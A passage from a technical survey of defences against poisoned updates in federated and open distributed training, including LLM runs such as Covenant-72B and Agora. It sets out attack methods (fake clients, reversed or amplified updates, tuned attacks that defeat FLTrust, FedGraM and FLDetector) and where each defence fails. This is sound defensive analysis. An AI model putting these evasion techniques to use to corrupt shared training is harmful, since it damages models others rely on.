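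Cao and Gong also tested a length limit with the trimmed mean. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, the best accuracy with 100 fake clients was 68 percent, compared with 85 percent with neither an attack nor a limit. This is consistent with the production study, because the fake clients made up 9 percent of all clients, far more than the shares at which norm bounding worked well.

A year before MPAF, Shejwalkar and colleagues assumed that production systems have adequate protection against fake accounts. They argued that if an attacker can run millions of fake accounts, the provider should improve its device attestation before deploying federated learning. Attestation checks that a client is a genuine device running approved software. An emulated phone should fail a working check, so MPAF mainly threatens systems that lack one.

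Mozaffari and colleagues, one of whom also worked on the production study, accept that attackers cannot easily add fake clients to services such as Gboard or Apple's Siri, but they consider apps built on third-party code more exposed. A system that trains on social media accounts may already include many fake accounts. Cameras and routers are another weak point, because criminals already sell access to large numbers of infected devices.

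They also describe a hybrid attack, in which the attacker takes over a few real clients, trains an image generator on their data and gives the generated images to fake clients. The fake clients can then compute realistic updates and use them to design harmful ones. The table shows the loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10, in percentage points, when attackers made up about 10 percent of all clients. The prices assume that an infected device costs $1 and that only one in a hundred has the target app.

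| Attackers | Price | Norm bounding, τ = 0.5 | Multi-Krum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 112 fake clients without data | $112 | 26.3 | 1.3 |
| 1 compromised and 110 fake | $111 | 29.4 | 35.2 |
| 5 compromised and 106 fake | $500 | 34.1 | 47.8 |
| 100 compromised | $10,000 | 37.1 | 49.3 |

Having real data barely helps an attacker against norm bounding, because this defense accepts updates no matter how unusual they look. Multi-Krum prevented nearly all the harm from fake clients without data, but it failed once the attacker controlled a single real client.

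These prices are low because the simulated system is small. For a system with a million genuine clients, the first attack would cost about $111,000 and the last about $10 million. The two sides of the dispute mostly agree about the effect of a given share of attackers but disagree about what share is realistic, which depends on who can join the system.

### Length limits on encrypted updates

The server can apply norm bounding directly only if it sees each update. Under secure aggregation, each pair of clients agrees on random numbers that one adds to its update and the other subtracts from its own. These masks hide the individual updates from the server but cancel in the sum. *Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) notes that secure aggregation protects only confidentiality and does not stop a client from submitting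 a harmful update.

Honest clients can shorten their own updates, but the server cannot trust attackers to do so, so it needs a zero-knowledge proof from each client. Such a proof shows that a hidden value meets a condition without revealing anything else about the value. In Lycklama and colleagues' system, RoFL, a client sends a cryptographic commitment to each entry of its update, which hides the entry but prevents the client from changing it later. The client then proves that the committed update is within the size limit.

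RoFL can limit the size of each entry in an update or the length of the whole update. A limit on length needs additional proofs because the encrypted calculation works with remainders after division by a large number q. If q were 101, squared entries that add up to 102 would count as 1, so a very long update could pass as a short one. Clients must therefore also prove that each entry is small enough to prevent this.

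A limit on each entry takes fewer resources to prove but allows longer updates. In a model with a million parameters, an attacker who sets every entry to the maximum B can send an update of length 1,000B. An honest update with a few large entries and many small ones may be much shorter.

To save time, the server can check a random sample of entries after the clients have committed to them. If 1 percent of 100,000 entries exceed the limit and the server checks 1,000, it misses all of them only about once in 24,000 attempts. But if an attacker makes only one entry too large, the same check misses it 99 percent of the time, and one huge value in the output layer could make a classifier choose the same class for every input. Lycklama and colleagues acknowledge that an attack on very few parameters is possible but think it would have to be extremely sophisticated. That seems less true of an attacker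 who only wants to ruin the model.

For a small model with 8,192 parameters and a limit on each entry of the update, creating the proof took 5.5 seconds on a 16-core server and checking it took 0.57 seconds. The time grows in proportion to the number of parameters, so creating a proof for a million parameters would take about 11 minutes without further optimization. RoFL reduces the delay by letting the next round of training begin while the server is still checking proofs. If a proof fails, the server cancels the new round and restores the earlier model.

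Attackers may also be able to stall training by violating the encryption protocol, without sending a harmful gradient. In RoFL, the server abandons a round if clients use inconsistent masks. *Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo, 2025) presents a system that completes the sum despite such disruption. It needs three exchanges of messages between the server and clients, while an earlier system with the same protection needs 9 to 13 with 1,000 clients. The performance tests assume that at most 5 percent of clients are hostile and at most 5 percent drop out.

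Armadillo guarantees that hostile clients can affect the result only by submitting values within the permitted range. That range includes a reversed update of normal length, so the share of hostile clients needed to cancel the honest clients' update is still ρ/(1 + ρ) in encrypted training.

### Proving a check on direction

Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning*, use zero-knowledge proofs for a different purpose. Their server sees every update, so the system does not provide secure aggregation. The proofs instead let clients and outside auditors confirm that the server followed its own filtering rule. Each round has four steps:

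1. Each client rescales its update to a standard length and publishes commitments to the result and to the original length. It also gives the server the values themselves.
2. The server adds up the rescaled updates and computes the cosine similarity between each update and this sum.
3. It rejects updates whose similarity is below a threshold, restores the others to their original lengths and averages them.
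4. It publishes proofs that the similarities, the decisions and the average are correct, without revealing any update or how many it rejected.

This does constrain direction, because a reversed update has a negative similarity and fails the check as long as the sum points the right way. But attackers also contribute to the sum. Because the rescaled updates all have the same length, attackers who send identical opposing vectors reverse the sum once their share exceeds ρ/(1 + ρ), the same limit as for norm bounding, and the filter then favours their updates.

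The threshold is also hard to choose. When honest updates all have the same length, their average similarity to their own mean is exactly ρ. The timing tests used a threshold of 0.903, which would reject most honest updates if ρ were 0.2. The paper sometimes describes the vectors as whole models instead of updates, and whole models would pass more easily. For example, if a model has length 10 and an honest round changes it by 1 at a right angle, the honest result and the reversed one still have a similarity of 0.98, so the check would not catch the reversal.

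The scheme does not limit the length of a client's update. The optional proof about a client's input confirms only that the rescaled update has the standard length, and the server later restores the original length. Suppose one client in ten sends 1,000 times the honest update on the toy loss, with η = 0.1. The update points in the same direction as the honest one, so it passes the check, but the step overshoots so far that the error grows about ninefold in each round. A server would need to add a length limit to prevent this.

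In tests with 20 to 30 clients, the method lost an average of 2.7 points of accuracy across six attacks and three datasets, compared with 2.8 for the median. None of the six attacks used an extremely long update in the right direction. At the sizes tested, generating and checking the proofs took minutes, and storing them took hundreds of megabytes. The largest proofs grow with the number of parameters times the number of clients. Lesaignoux and colleagues therefore recommend the scheme for small groups of institutions, such as hospitals training on medical scans, where collecting the data takes much longer than a round of training.

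## Checking an update's direction or its effect on the loss

The cosine check by Lesaignoux and colleagues compares each update with the sum of all updates, which a large enough group of attackers can reverse. A server with some trusted training examples can instead compute a reference gradient that no client influences. The server can then detect an update that reverses training because it makes an angle of more than 90 degrees with the reference gradient and raises the loss on the trusted examples when applied. Checking either the angle or the loss requires the server to see each update separately, which ordinary secure aggregation prevents.

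### FLTrust

Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, give the server a small root dataset, with 100 examples in most of their tests. Each round has four steps:

1. The server trains on the root dataset in the same way as a client and obtains its own update g₀.
2. It computes the cosine similarity cᵢ between g₀ and each client's update gᵢ.
3. It sets negative similarities to zero. The result is the client's trust score.
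4. It rescales every update to the length of g₀ and averages them, weighted by trust score.

The combined step is therefore

a = Σ max(cᵢ, 0) · (‖g₀‖/‖gᵢ‖) · gᵢ / Σ max(cᵢ, 0)

Suppose a model has two parameters and g₀ = (1, 0). Two honest clients send updates with a mean of (1, −0.5), and an attacker reverses this mean with λ = 10.

| Client | Update | Cosine with g₀ | Trust score | Rescaled update |
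|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 | 0.8 | (0.8, 0.6) |
| Honest | (1.2, −1.6) | 0.6 | 0.6 | (0.6, −0.8) |
| Attacker | (−10, 5) | −0.89 | 0 | (−0.89, 0.45) |

Plain averaging gives (−2.67, 1.33), a step in the wrong direction. FLTrust gives (0.71, 0).

Setting negative scores to zero is essential. A negative weight would reverse the attacker's update, but it would also shrink the sum of weights that the server divides by. In the example, the first coordinate of the step would grow from 0.71 to 3.56. A second identical attacker would make the sum negative and reverse the step. When Cao and colleagues kept the negative weights, the error rate on MNIST rose from 5 to 28 percent without an attack, and to at least 90 percent under every attack.

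Scaling updates to equal length matters because an attacker could otherwise send an enormous update at just under 90 degrees to g₀. Without this scaling, an amplified backdoor attack raised the error rate to 94 percent. The untargeted attacks in the same test did not rely on length, and the error rate under them stayed between 6 and 8 percent.

Cao and colleagues prove a bound on the final error for any number of attackers, but its condition seems impossible to meet. With step size α, smallest curvature μ and largest curvature L, an honest step is guaranteed to reduce the distance to the optimum by only a fraction αμ. The proof allows for an increase of up to 2αL, which is always larger.

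Every update with a positive trust score has a positive inner product with the server's own gradient, g₀, so the weighted average of these updates does too. Attackers therefore cannot make the server step against g₀, however many of them there are.

Attackers can only slow progress along g₀. Suppose all honest updates have the same cosine similarity to g₀, and attackers choose the similarity of their own updates to do the most harm. Progress along g₀ then falls to 94 percent of normal if attackers are 20 percent of clients, 83 percent if they are half, and 48 percent if they are 90 percent.

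In experiments with 20 hostile clients out of 100, FLTrust's error rate on CIFAR-10 was 18 percent without an attack and 20 percent under an attack tailored to it. The tailored attack starts from a directed deviation update and repeatedly adjusts its direction to do more harm. The error rate stayed near normal when 40 to 60 percent of clients were hostile, depending on the dataset.

The main remaining weakness is that an update can also push the model at right angles to g₀. Because g₀ is computed from only 100 examples, it is noisy, and an honest update may have a cosine similarity to it of only 0.1. Attackers who can estimate g₀ well could reach 0.7. If they made up 20 percent of clients, they would then hold 64 percent of the total weight. Their updates would move the model about as far sideways as forward along g₀, and the sideways movement would add up if it were in the same direction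 every round. This may explain why PoisonedFL defeated FLTrust on CIFAR-10.

### Unrepresentative trusted data

FLTrust works only if the root dataset resembles the clients' data. Cao and colleagues tested this by drawing a growing share of the root dataset from a single class. The table shows error rates on CIFAR-10, where each class makes up 10 percent of an even mix.

| Root examples from one class | No attack | Fitted attack |
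|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 20% |
| 40% | 18% | 27% |
| 60% | 21% | 68% |
| 80% | 90% | 90% |

At 60 percent, the model still trains almost normally when nobody attacks, but most of the protection is gone. An operator would not notice this from the accuracy of an ordinary run.

FLTrust can also give an honest client with unusual data a trust score of zero. In the earlier example, eight clients sent w and two sent w − 5, and the server could not tell from the updates whether the two were attackers or honest clients with different data. If the root data resemble the majority's, g₀ = w. For any w between 0 and 5, FLTrust then ignores the two clients and the model settles at w = 0, which is correct only if they are attackers. Because FLTrust uses the root data to decide which clients to trust, any bias in those data carries over to the model.

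A small root dataset is cheap to collect, for instance by paying people to label digits, but the server still needs the clients' updates to train an accurate model. A model trained on the root data alone had an error rate of 21 percent on MNIST, compared with 5 percent for FLTrust.

### Sign votes and flip scores

A server without trusted data can still compare the directions of clients' updates if it assumes that most clients are honest. In sign-based majority voting, each client votes on whether each parameter should go up or down, and the server moves the parameter by a fixed amount in the direction with more votes. Amplifying an update doesn't help an attacker because the server uses only the signs of its entries.

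With an odd number of clients, the winning sign is the sign of the coordinate-wise median. The vote therefore has the same weakness as the median, which is that attackers can reverse it in any coordinate where the gradient is small compared with the noise.

Voting also ignores how strongly each client's data favour a change. Suppose eight hospitals each send +1 for some parameter and two that treat a rare disease each send −9. The mean is −1, but the vote is positive, so the server moves the parameter in the opposite direction from the one averaging would give, even though nobody is attacking.

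A related method, robust learning rate (RLR), uses the votes to choose the direction of the server's step. As Wu and colleagues describe it, for each parameter the server subtracts the smaller number of votes from the larger. If the difference is below a threshold, the server reverses the sign of that parameter's learning rate. The idea is that a narrow vote is a sign of a backdoor, which the server should train away.

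This rule can make an untargeted attack more damaging. With ten clients, a threshold of 4 and a vote of seven to three, the server takes a normal step. If one of the seven is an attacker and switches sides, the vote becomes six to four, and the server reverses its step and climbs the loss in that coordinate. Honest clients could cause the same reversal near an optimum, where their signs disagree more often. In tests by Wu and colleagues on CIFAR-10 with moderately different data, RLR's accuracy was within two percentage points of plain averaging under all seven attacks.

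TESSERACT, a 2021 defence against directed deviation attacks, compares each update with the server's previous step. Its flip score is the sum of the squares of the update's entries whose signs are opposite to those in the previous step. Clients whose scores are far from the others' lose reputation, which reduces their weight in later rounds.

The flip score assumes that the previous step was sound and that honest clients rarely change direction by much. Suppose the signs of the last step were (+, +, −). An attacker who sends (−1, −1, 1) scores 3, while an honest client with rare data who sends (0.5, −2, −1) scores 4. Near an optimum, honest gradients change sign often, so a high score is weaker evidence of an attack.

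### Scoring an update by the change in loss

A loss check tests the effect of an update instead of its direction. The server applies the update to a copy of the model, using a test step β, and compares the loss on some trusted examples before and after:

score(g) = L(w) − L(w − βg)

A positive score means the update lowered the loss. Zeno (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2019) subtracts a penalty for large updates from this score, then averages the updates with the highest results.

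For a small β, the score is approximately

β⟨∇L(w), g⟩ − (β²/2) · gᵀHg

where H is the matrix of the loss's curvatures. The second term shrinks faster than the first as β gets smaller, so the sign of the score eventually depends only on the inner product with the trusted gradient. A loss check with a tiny step therefore gives the same verdict as a direction check. It is also the criterion that Xie, Koyejo and Gupta proposed in *Fall of Empires*.

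The two checks differ once the curvature term matters. On the toy loss w²/2, suppose a client sends k times the honest gradient. The score is

βkw²(1 − βk/2)

which is negative if k is greater than 2/β. With β = 0.1, the check rejects an update more than 20 times too long, even though it points in the right direction. A cosine check would accept it. A direct reversal can't pass by being short or long, because on a convex loss moving up the gradient always increases the loss.

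The same term can make honest updates fail. Suppose the noise in an honest update is three times as long as the gradient and the loss has the same curvature h in every direction. The noise makes the curvature term ten times as large on average, so the update lowers the expected loss only if β is below 0.2/h, compared with 2/h without noise. Averaging 15 such updates reduces the noise and raises the limit to 1.25/h. If the server's normal step size is between 0.2/h and 1.25/h, it could reject every update when testing them individually, although their average would improve the model.

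Noise in the trusted data is a separate problem that a smaller β does not solve. Suppose the best model is w = 0, but the trusted examples happen to favour w = 0.3. At w = 0.2, an honest update moves the model towards 0 and raises the trusted loss, while an attacker who reverses that update gets a positive score. A direction check also favours the attacker, because the update computed on the trusted data points towards 0.3.

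Some servers compare error rates instead of losses. In RONI, another defence that Wu and colleagues tested, the server builds the global model with and without each client's contribution and removes the contributions that increase the error rate most. With 100 test images, the error rate can only change in steps of one percentage point, so a harmful update may not change it. When 10 percent of clients were hostile, RONI reached 74.3 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the directed deviation attack but 23.3 percent under min-sum. Cao and colleagues note that earlier tests found this kind of filtering ineffective in many cases.

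### FedGraM

Wu and colleagues' FedGraM method needs only one trusted example per class. It evaluates each client's model using its embeddings, the lists of numbers that the layers before the final classifier produce for each input. In a useful model, embeddings of different classes should point in different directions.

The server feeds its examples to each model, scales the resulting embeddings to length 1 and computes the cosine similarity of every pair. These similarities form the model's Gram matrix. The model's score is the square root of the sum of the matrix's squared entries. The server removes the 30 percent of models with the highest scores and averages the rest.

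With three classes and a similarity of 0.2 between each pair, the score is √(3 + 6 × 0.2²) = 1.8. If the similarities rise to 0.9, the score rises to 2.8. Ten CIFAR-10 images can therefore give a continuous measure of quality, while an error rate on them could take only 11 values.

Wu and colleagues simulated 500 clients with moderately different data, 10 percent of them hostile. The table shows the highest accuracy reached on CIFAR-10.

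| Attack | Plain averaging | FedGraM |
|---|---|---|
| ALIE | 66.7% | 72.5% |
| Directed deviation | 38.7% | 73.7% |
| Min-max | 48.6% | 72.7% |
| Min-sum | 18.0% | 71.3% |
| MPAF | 28.5% | 73.4% |

Raising the share of attackers to 15 percent made almost no difference under the first three attacks. But FedGraM always removes 30 percent of the models, so these tests provide little evidence about how it handles larger groups of attackers. When the server's examples did not cover every class, FedGraM did not stop the min-sum attack on any of the three datasets tested.

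An attacker who knows the method can also produce well-separated embeddings without a useful model. Wu and colleagues trained hostile models to push the embeddings of all examples apart, including those from the same class. This reduced FedGraM's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 22.0 percent when clients had similar data. Accuracy recovered to 72.3 percent when the server applied the trimmed mean to the models that passed the check, because the hostile models differed greatly from the honest ones. But the attack was not designed to defeat this combination, so the recovery may overstate how well the combined defense works.

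### Checking the change that the server applies

Another weakness of FedGraM is that it scores only the layers that produce embeddings, while the server averages the whole model. A model with the same embeddings as an honest client's model but a harmful final layer would get the same score.

A check on direction or loss is reliable only if the server tests the same change that it later applies. If the server rescales, compresses or combines an update after testing it, the result may have a different effect. In low-rank fine-tuning, each client sends two small matrices separately, but only their product changes the model, so a server that checks each matrix alone does not test the change to the model.

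### Gauntlet and Covenant-72B

Loss scoring has been used in a large open training run. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model with 72 billion parameters that participants trained over the internet on about 1.1 trillion tokens, or pieces of text. Anyone with at least eight Nvidia B200 processors could join without approval and earn cryptocurrency. In each round, each participant trained for 30 local steps and uploaded a compressed update.

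The run used a scoring system called Gauntlet, which Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, had introduced with a model of 1.2 billion parameters. A computer called a validator scores the updates and chooses which ones to include:

1. **Loss change.** The validator applies a peer's update to the model and measures the change in loss on a small sample of text. It does this for only some of the peers in each round.
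2. **Assigned data.** Each peer has to train on text that the system assigns to it. The validator checks whether the update lowers the loss more on this text than on other text. Someone who copies another peer's update should fail this test.
3. **Persistent ranking.** Loss scores vary widely from round to round, so the validator ranks the peers it tests together and updates a long-term rating, as in competitive games.
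4. **Fast checks.** The validator also checks more peers for late or badly formatted uploads and for models that are out of date.
5. **Median length.** Before averaging, the system scales updates relative to their median length, so that one huge update cannot dominate.

The 2025 paper gives a formula for the second test. After each evaluation, the validator updates a running value μ:

μ ← γμ + (1 − γ) · sign(score on assigned text − score on random text)

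μ moves towards 1 for a peer that does the assigned work and stays near 0 for one that ignores it. It should move towards −1 for a peer that reverses its gradient, because that peer's update raises the loss most on the text it trained on. A peer's overall score is μ times its long-term rating. This works as intended only if ratings stay positive, since a negative μ times a negative rating would give a positive score.

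Testing an update differs from applying it, and this affects some design choices. Lidin and colleagues found in 2025 that testing a single update at too large a step size tended to give negative scores and inconsistent rankings, so they made the test step smaller than the training step. In the 1.2-billion-parameter run, the system moved each parameter according to the sign of the averaged update, so the validator also took the signs of each update it tested. The test still doesn't match training exactly, because the sign of an average can differ from the signs of most of the updates in it.

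Partial testing also delays detection. In the earlier run, the validator tested five peers per round and averaged the top 15. With at least 15 peers, each would wait an average of three or more rounds between full tests. A trusted peer that turned hostile could contribute harmful updates between tests. According to the paper, a single bad update may get through before the system reduces the peer's score.

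Length scaling limits the damage from such an update. Covenant-72B averaged 16.9 contributing peers per round. Suppose one of 17 peers sends an update of typical length pointing directly opposite the honest mean, and that mean is half as long as a typical update. The step in that round would be about 18 percent shorter but would still point in the same direction as the honest mean.

### Evidence of attacks on the open runs

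Little is known about how often anyone tried to sabotage these runs. In the 2025 paper, Lidin and colleagues say that giving all updates equal length greatly reduced the influence of faulty or malicious peers, but they give no measurements. Their simulations compared a normal peer with one that trained on twice as much text and one that was three rounds behind, but did not include a deliberate attack.

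In the Covenant-72B run, an average of 24.4 peers submitted updates in each round, and the system excluded 7.5 of them. Lidin and colleagues attribute exclusions to failed checks, low quality and suspected copying, among other causes. The number excluded is not a count of attackers, because the system accepted at most 20 updates per round and would have excluded at least 4.4 on average even if all of them had been good. Payment may also have attracted more people who wanted to earn tokens with little work than people who wanted to ruin the model.

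The finished model scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects, compared with 65.6 percent for LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta trained in a data centre on nearly twice as much text. Training therefore succeeded despite open participation, but this does not show that Gauntlet stopped an attack, because nobody knows how many hostile updates arrived or how the run would have gone without scoring.

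A mild attack would also be hard to recognise in such a run. Late in training, the loss and several other measures began to level off, so the team reduced the server's step size from 1 to 0.65. There is no evidence that attackers caused this plateau, but a small persistent bias would have the same effect.

### Agora

Agora, a system released in July 2026, relies mainly on controlling who can join. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026, *Agora*) report that 330 contributor nodes, most with consumer graphics cards, helped train a model of 8.6 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens in 40 days. Pluralis, the company behind the system, also ran nodes itself.

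A central service checks each new participant's hardware and connection and verifies that it is running the unmodified software. The service then issues a short-lived signed credential, and other nodes refuse connections from anyone without one. The operator can exclude a participant by not renewing its credential.

The model is divided into seven consecutive stages, and each node holds only one. Several nodes train separate copies of the same stage and periodically average part of their weights, but only Pluralis nodes calculate the averages. When averaging, they weight each copy by the number of examples it has processed and leave out nodes that respond too slowly, but they do not compare directions or losses.

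This makes the system rely heavily on the software check. In one middle stage, contributors held 12 of the 16 copies, so they could have outvoted the company's nodes if enough of them had run altered code. A loss check would be harder to add than in Gauntlet, because one stage cannot produce a loss by itself and the server would have to run it with the other six. A hostile node could also return false intermediate results during training, which a check on the averaged weights alone might miss.

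The evidence about attacks is again indirect. The service rejected about 3.3 million requests to join, but 89 percent of these arrived when the run was full, and most of the rest were malformed. Modified software was one of several causes that together accounted for less than 0.5 percent of the rejections, and a single client often sent thousands of requests. The training loss ended at 2.41 and, for the first 27,000 of the 60,000 steps, stayed close to that of a reference run on a reliable cluster. This suggests that slow and disappearing nodes did little harm, but the comparison did not include deliberate attackers.

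## Defences compared on the same attacks

Experiments with simulated attackers can measure how well a defence works, which the open training runs cannot, but most papers test their own defence in their own set-up. *Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 50 defence papers. About 30 percent of them used only MNIST, about half gave all clients similar data, and about 40 percent relied on simple attacks such as label flipping or sign flipping.

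### Why results from separate papers cannot be ranked

Papers can mean quite different things by "uneven data". Khan and colleagues ran the directed deviation attack against the trimmed mean on Fashion-MNIST, with 20 hostile clients among 100, and divided the images in two common ways. The first method forms groups of clients and gives each group extra images of one class, so clients in the same group still have similar data. The second draws each client's mix of classes at random from a Dirichlet distribution, whose parameter sets how unequal the mixes are. At the most uneven settings, the attack lowered accuracy from 84 to 75 percent with the first method and from 86 to 59 percent with the second.

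The number of local steps also matters. When clients sent one gradient per round for 2,000 rounds, the same attack lowered accuracy on MNIST from 96 to 81 percent. With federated averaging and well-chosen settings, the model reached 98 percent accuracy in 50 rounds, and the attack lowered its accuracy only to 96 percent.

The choice of optimiser sometimes affects accuracy more than the choice of aggregation rule. Bolatov and colleagues tested three rules against sign flipping on MNIST, applying nearest-neighbour mixing before each. Accuracy was 76.5 to 78.8 percent with ordinary momentum and a constant step size, about 82 percent when the step size shrank over time, and about 86 percent when the server also fixed the length of each step. With fixed-length steps, the three rules were within 0.1 percentage points of one another.

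Attack strength varies just as much. *Differentially private federated learning with Byzantine-robust aggregation* (2026) describes sign flipping with λ = 2 by 5 of 20 clients as a strong test. If clients have similar data, this attack shortens the average step to a quarter of its length, and reversing the step would take a λ above 3. *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (2026), a study of training across hospitals, uses inner product manipulation with λ = 0.5, which reverses a plain average only if attackers send more than two thirds of the updates.

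The name "mimic" can mislead because two papers use it for different attacks. In the original attack by Karimireddy and colleagues, attackers copy an honest client. In the tests by Bolatov and colleagues, attackers behave honestly for 50 rounds and then send −2ḡ, which is inner product manipulation with λ = 2.

### A fixed λ and a tuned one

The choice of λ can change the ranking of the defences, as in the nine-value example from the section on the median and Krum. Six honest clients send 0, 0.02, 0.14, 0.26, 0.38 and 0.5, with a mean of 0.217, and three attackers each send −λ times that mean. The table shows the combined step. The trimmed mean removes three values from each end.

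| λ | Plain mean | Median | Trimmed mean | Krum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.137 | 0.02 | 0.053 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.072 | 0.02 | 0.053 | −0.217 |
| 10 | −0.578 | 0.02 | 0.053 | 0.14 |

Of the four rules, Krum gives the result closest to the honest mean at λ = 10, but it is the only one that steps backwards at λ = 1. Testing only λ = 10 would therefore make Krum look like the best rule. A fair comparison has to search for the worst λ for each rule separately.

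Khan and colleagues found a similar problem with FLDetector, which predicts each client's next update and flags clients that deviate from the prediction. FLDetector identified every attacker on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST under a standard attack. Khan and colleagues then designed an attack against it in which attackers calculate the same prediction and add a perturbation about as large as an ordinary prediction error. Under this attack, FLDetector missed at least some attackers in all but one of the tested combinations of dataset, training algorithm and proportion of attackers.

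### FLPoison

Zhang and colleagues built FLPoison, a benchmark that runs 15 attacks against 17 defences in one set-up. Eight of the attacks manipulate updates directly, and the other seven falsify training data, mostly to plant backdoors. The experiments used two of the three training algorithms that the software supports. In FedSGD, clients send one gradient per round, while in FedOpt they train for longer before sending an update, much as in federated averaging.

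The benchmark trains a small network on MNIST and the larger ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. All clients take part in every round, and their data is either similar or split unevenly using a Dirichlet distribution with parameter 0.5. The combinations add up to 2,040 settings.

The paper reports average accuracies, not the accuracy of each defence under each attack. The first table gives the average over all defences with one gradient per round.

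| Attack | MNIST, even | MNIST, uneven | CIFAR-10, even | CIFAR-10, uneven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.9% | 93.7% | 74.7% | 63.0% |
| Sign flipping | 51.5% | 42.3% | 57.8% | 44.9% |
| Inner product manipulation | 67.3% | 42.1% | 69.5% | 55.3% |
| Min-max | 87.2% | 27.6% | 67.1% | 49.9% |

Min-max was the least harmful of the three attacks on evenly split MNIST data and the most harmful on unevenly split data. This is consistent with the attack's distance limit, which grows as honest updates spread further apart.

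The next table gives each defence's average over the eight attacks on updates, again with one gradient per round.

| Defence | MNIST, even | MNIST, uneven | CIFAR-10, even | CIFAR-10, uneven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 71.2% | 47.0% | 57.4% | 51.1% |
| Krum | 70.4% | 45.5% | 65.8% | 43.9% |
| Multi-Krum | 70.3% | 46.0% | 67.1% | 46.0% |
| Trimmed mean | 72.6% | 39.8% | 62.6% | 56.1% |
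| Median | 91.9% | 52.3% | 71.4% | 61.0% |
| Geometric median | 66.2% | 45.3% | 66.7% | 63.4% |
| Centred clipping | 73.2% | 46.8% | 62.0% | 54.3% |
| Norm bounding | 82.6% | 61.8% | 65.8% | 63.5% |
| DnC | 95.1% | 66.1% | 75.2% | 52.3% |
| FLAME | 94.4% | 55.0% | 74.6% | 51.7% |
| FLTrust | 95.4% | 88.3% | 75.4% | 69.3% |

These figures are probably slightly too high, because the averages in the two tables agree only if each defence's figure also includes its run without an attack.

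FLTrust came first in every column, but the conditions favoured it because the server's trusted examples had the same distribution as the clients' data. DnC and FLAME did nearly as well on evenly split data but lost much of their advantage on unevenly split data. Krum and Multi-Krum did worse than plain averaging on unevenly split CIFAR-10 data. With longer local training, Multi-Krum's average there rose to 71.5 percent, compared with 56.8 percent for plain averaging.

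Some of the attacks were weak. ALIE lowered the average on evenly split CIFAR-10 data only from 74.7 to 74.4 percent. Zhang and colleagues explain that the original formula gave a very small shift and that the attack needs manual tuning. The values of λ for sign flipping and inner product manipulation are given in the code's configuration files and not in the paper, so a reader of the paper alone cannot tell how strong those attacks were.

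The paper reports computing time, but not each defence's accuracy without an attack. Krum, Multi-Krum, Bulyan, the median and the geometric median took 15 to 53 times as long as the plain mean in a test on MNIST, and DnC took 735 times as long. Directed deviation was the slowest attack, taking 97 times as long as normal training.

Zhang and colleagues varied the number of attackers in a separate test on MNIST with 50 clients, using only the strongest attacks and a few defences. As it rose from 5 to 24, accuracy fell by about 35 percent with Krum and 20 percent with FLAME, but only about 1 percent with FLTrust and DnC.

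### ByzFL

ByzFL, a software library by González and colleagues, lets researchers run their own comparisons. They use a single configuration file to set the number of honest and hostile clients, the data split, the attacks, the aggregation rule and the training algorithm. The algorithm can be federated averaging or training with one gradient per round. Researchers can also add a step before aggregation, such as clipping, bucketing or nearest-neighbour mixing.

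The library can tune attacks to the defence. For inner product manipulation and ALIE, it tries a range of strengths on the current honest updates and uses the one that moves the server's result furthest from the honest mean. In the nine-value example, this search would choose a λ close to 1 against Krum and the largest available λ against plain averaging.

The search covers one round at a time, so it can miss a smaller shift that does more harm by adding up over many rounds. It also measures distance but not direction. If the honest mean is 1, a combined step of 3 is further away than one of −0.5, but only the step of −0.5 moves the model backwards.

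For each combination of attacker number and data split, ByzFL runs every attack the tester lists, records the highest accuracy reached during training under each, and reports the lowest of these. A defence therefore cannot offset a failure against one attack by doing well against the others, as it can in FLPoison's averages. In one example, González and colleagues tested the trimmed mean combined with clipping and mixing, using 10 honest clients, 2 attackers and very uneven data. This defence did well under tuned ALIE but poorly under the other two attacks.

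The highest accuracy can hide a late collapse, as in the production study, but ByzFL also plots accuracy over the whole run.

### A comparison with hostile majorities

Shestakov and colleagues' test of inner product manipulation, mentioned earlier, was part of their 2026 comparison of twelve methods on CIFAR-10. They trained ResNet-18 for 200 rounds with 10 clients that had similar data, and tuned each method's settings separately. The table gives the highest accuracy for seven of the methods. Zeno, FLTrust and the last two methods in the table use trusted data.

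| Method | No attack | Sign flipping, 60% attackers | ALIE, 60% attackers | Inner product manipulation, 70% attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 91.7% | 33.1% | 14.5% | 10.0% |
| Centred clipping | 92.8% | 57.4% | 14.3% | 10.0% |
| Centred clipping with bucketing | 84.0% | 89.1% | 14.3% | 10.0% |
| FLTrust | 76.7% | 59.4% | 10.0% | 10.1% |
| Zeno | 91.9% | 85.9% | 10.1% | 12.4% |
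| TS-minimum-grad | 92.2% | 86.1% | 88.2% | 67.7% |
| Grad-BANT | 91.0% | 87.8% | 53.9% | 82.7% |

The first column shows how each defence affects accuracy when nobody attacks. FLTrust was 15 points less accurate than plain averaging, and bucketing was about 8 points less accurate. Both also slowed training. Plain averaging took 16 rounds to reach 60 percent accuracy, bucketing took 46 and FLTrust took 84.

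Some of the sign-flipping results are hard to explain. Centred clipping with bucketing did better under attack than without one, which suggests that tuning or chance can change a result by at least 5 points. The method has no trusted data, so when 60 percent of clients reverse their gradients, it should update the model in the wrong direction. Its accuracy rose instead, so the attack may have been weaker than a full reversal. The figure for plain averaging is also doubtful, because the same study reports that plain averaging reached 60 percent accuracy under this attack after 85 rounds.

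The attacker shares limit what the table can show about ordinary robust rules. Centred clipping has no guarantee against a hostile majority, so its failure under ALIE with 60 percent attackers is weak evidence of how it would do with 10 or 20 percent. FLTrust's results differ sharply from those in FLPoison, where it was the best defence, although both studies trained the same type of network on CIFAR-10.

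### What a sound test needs

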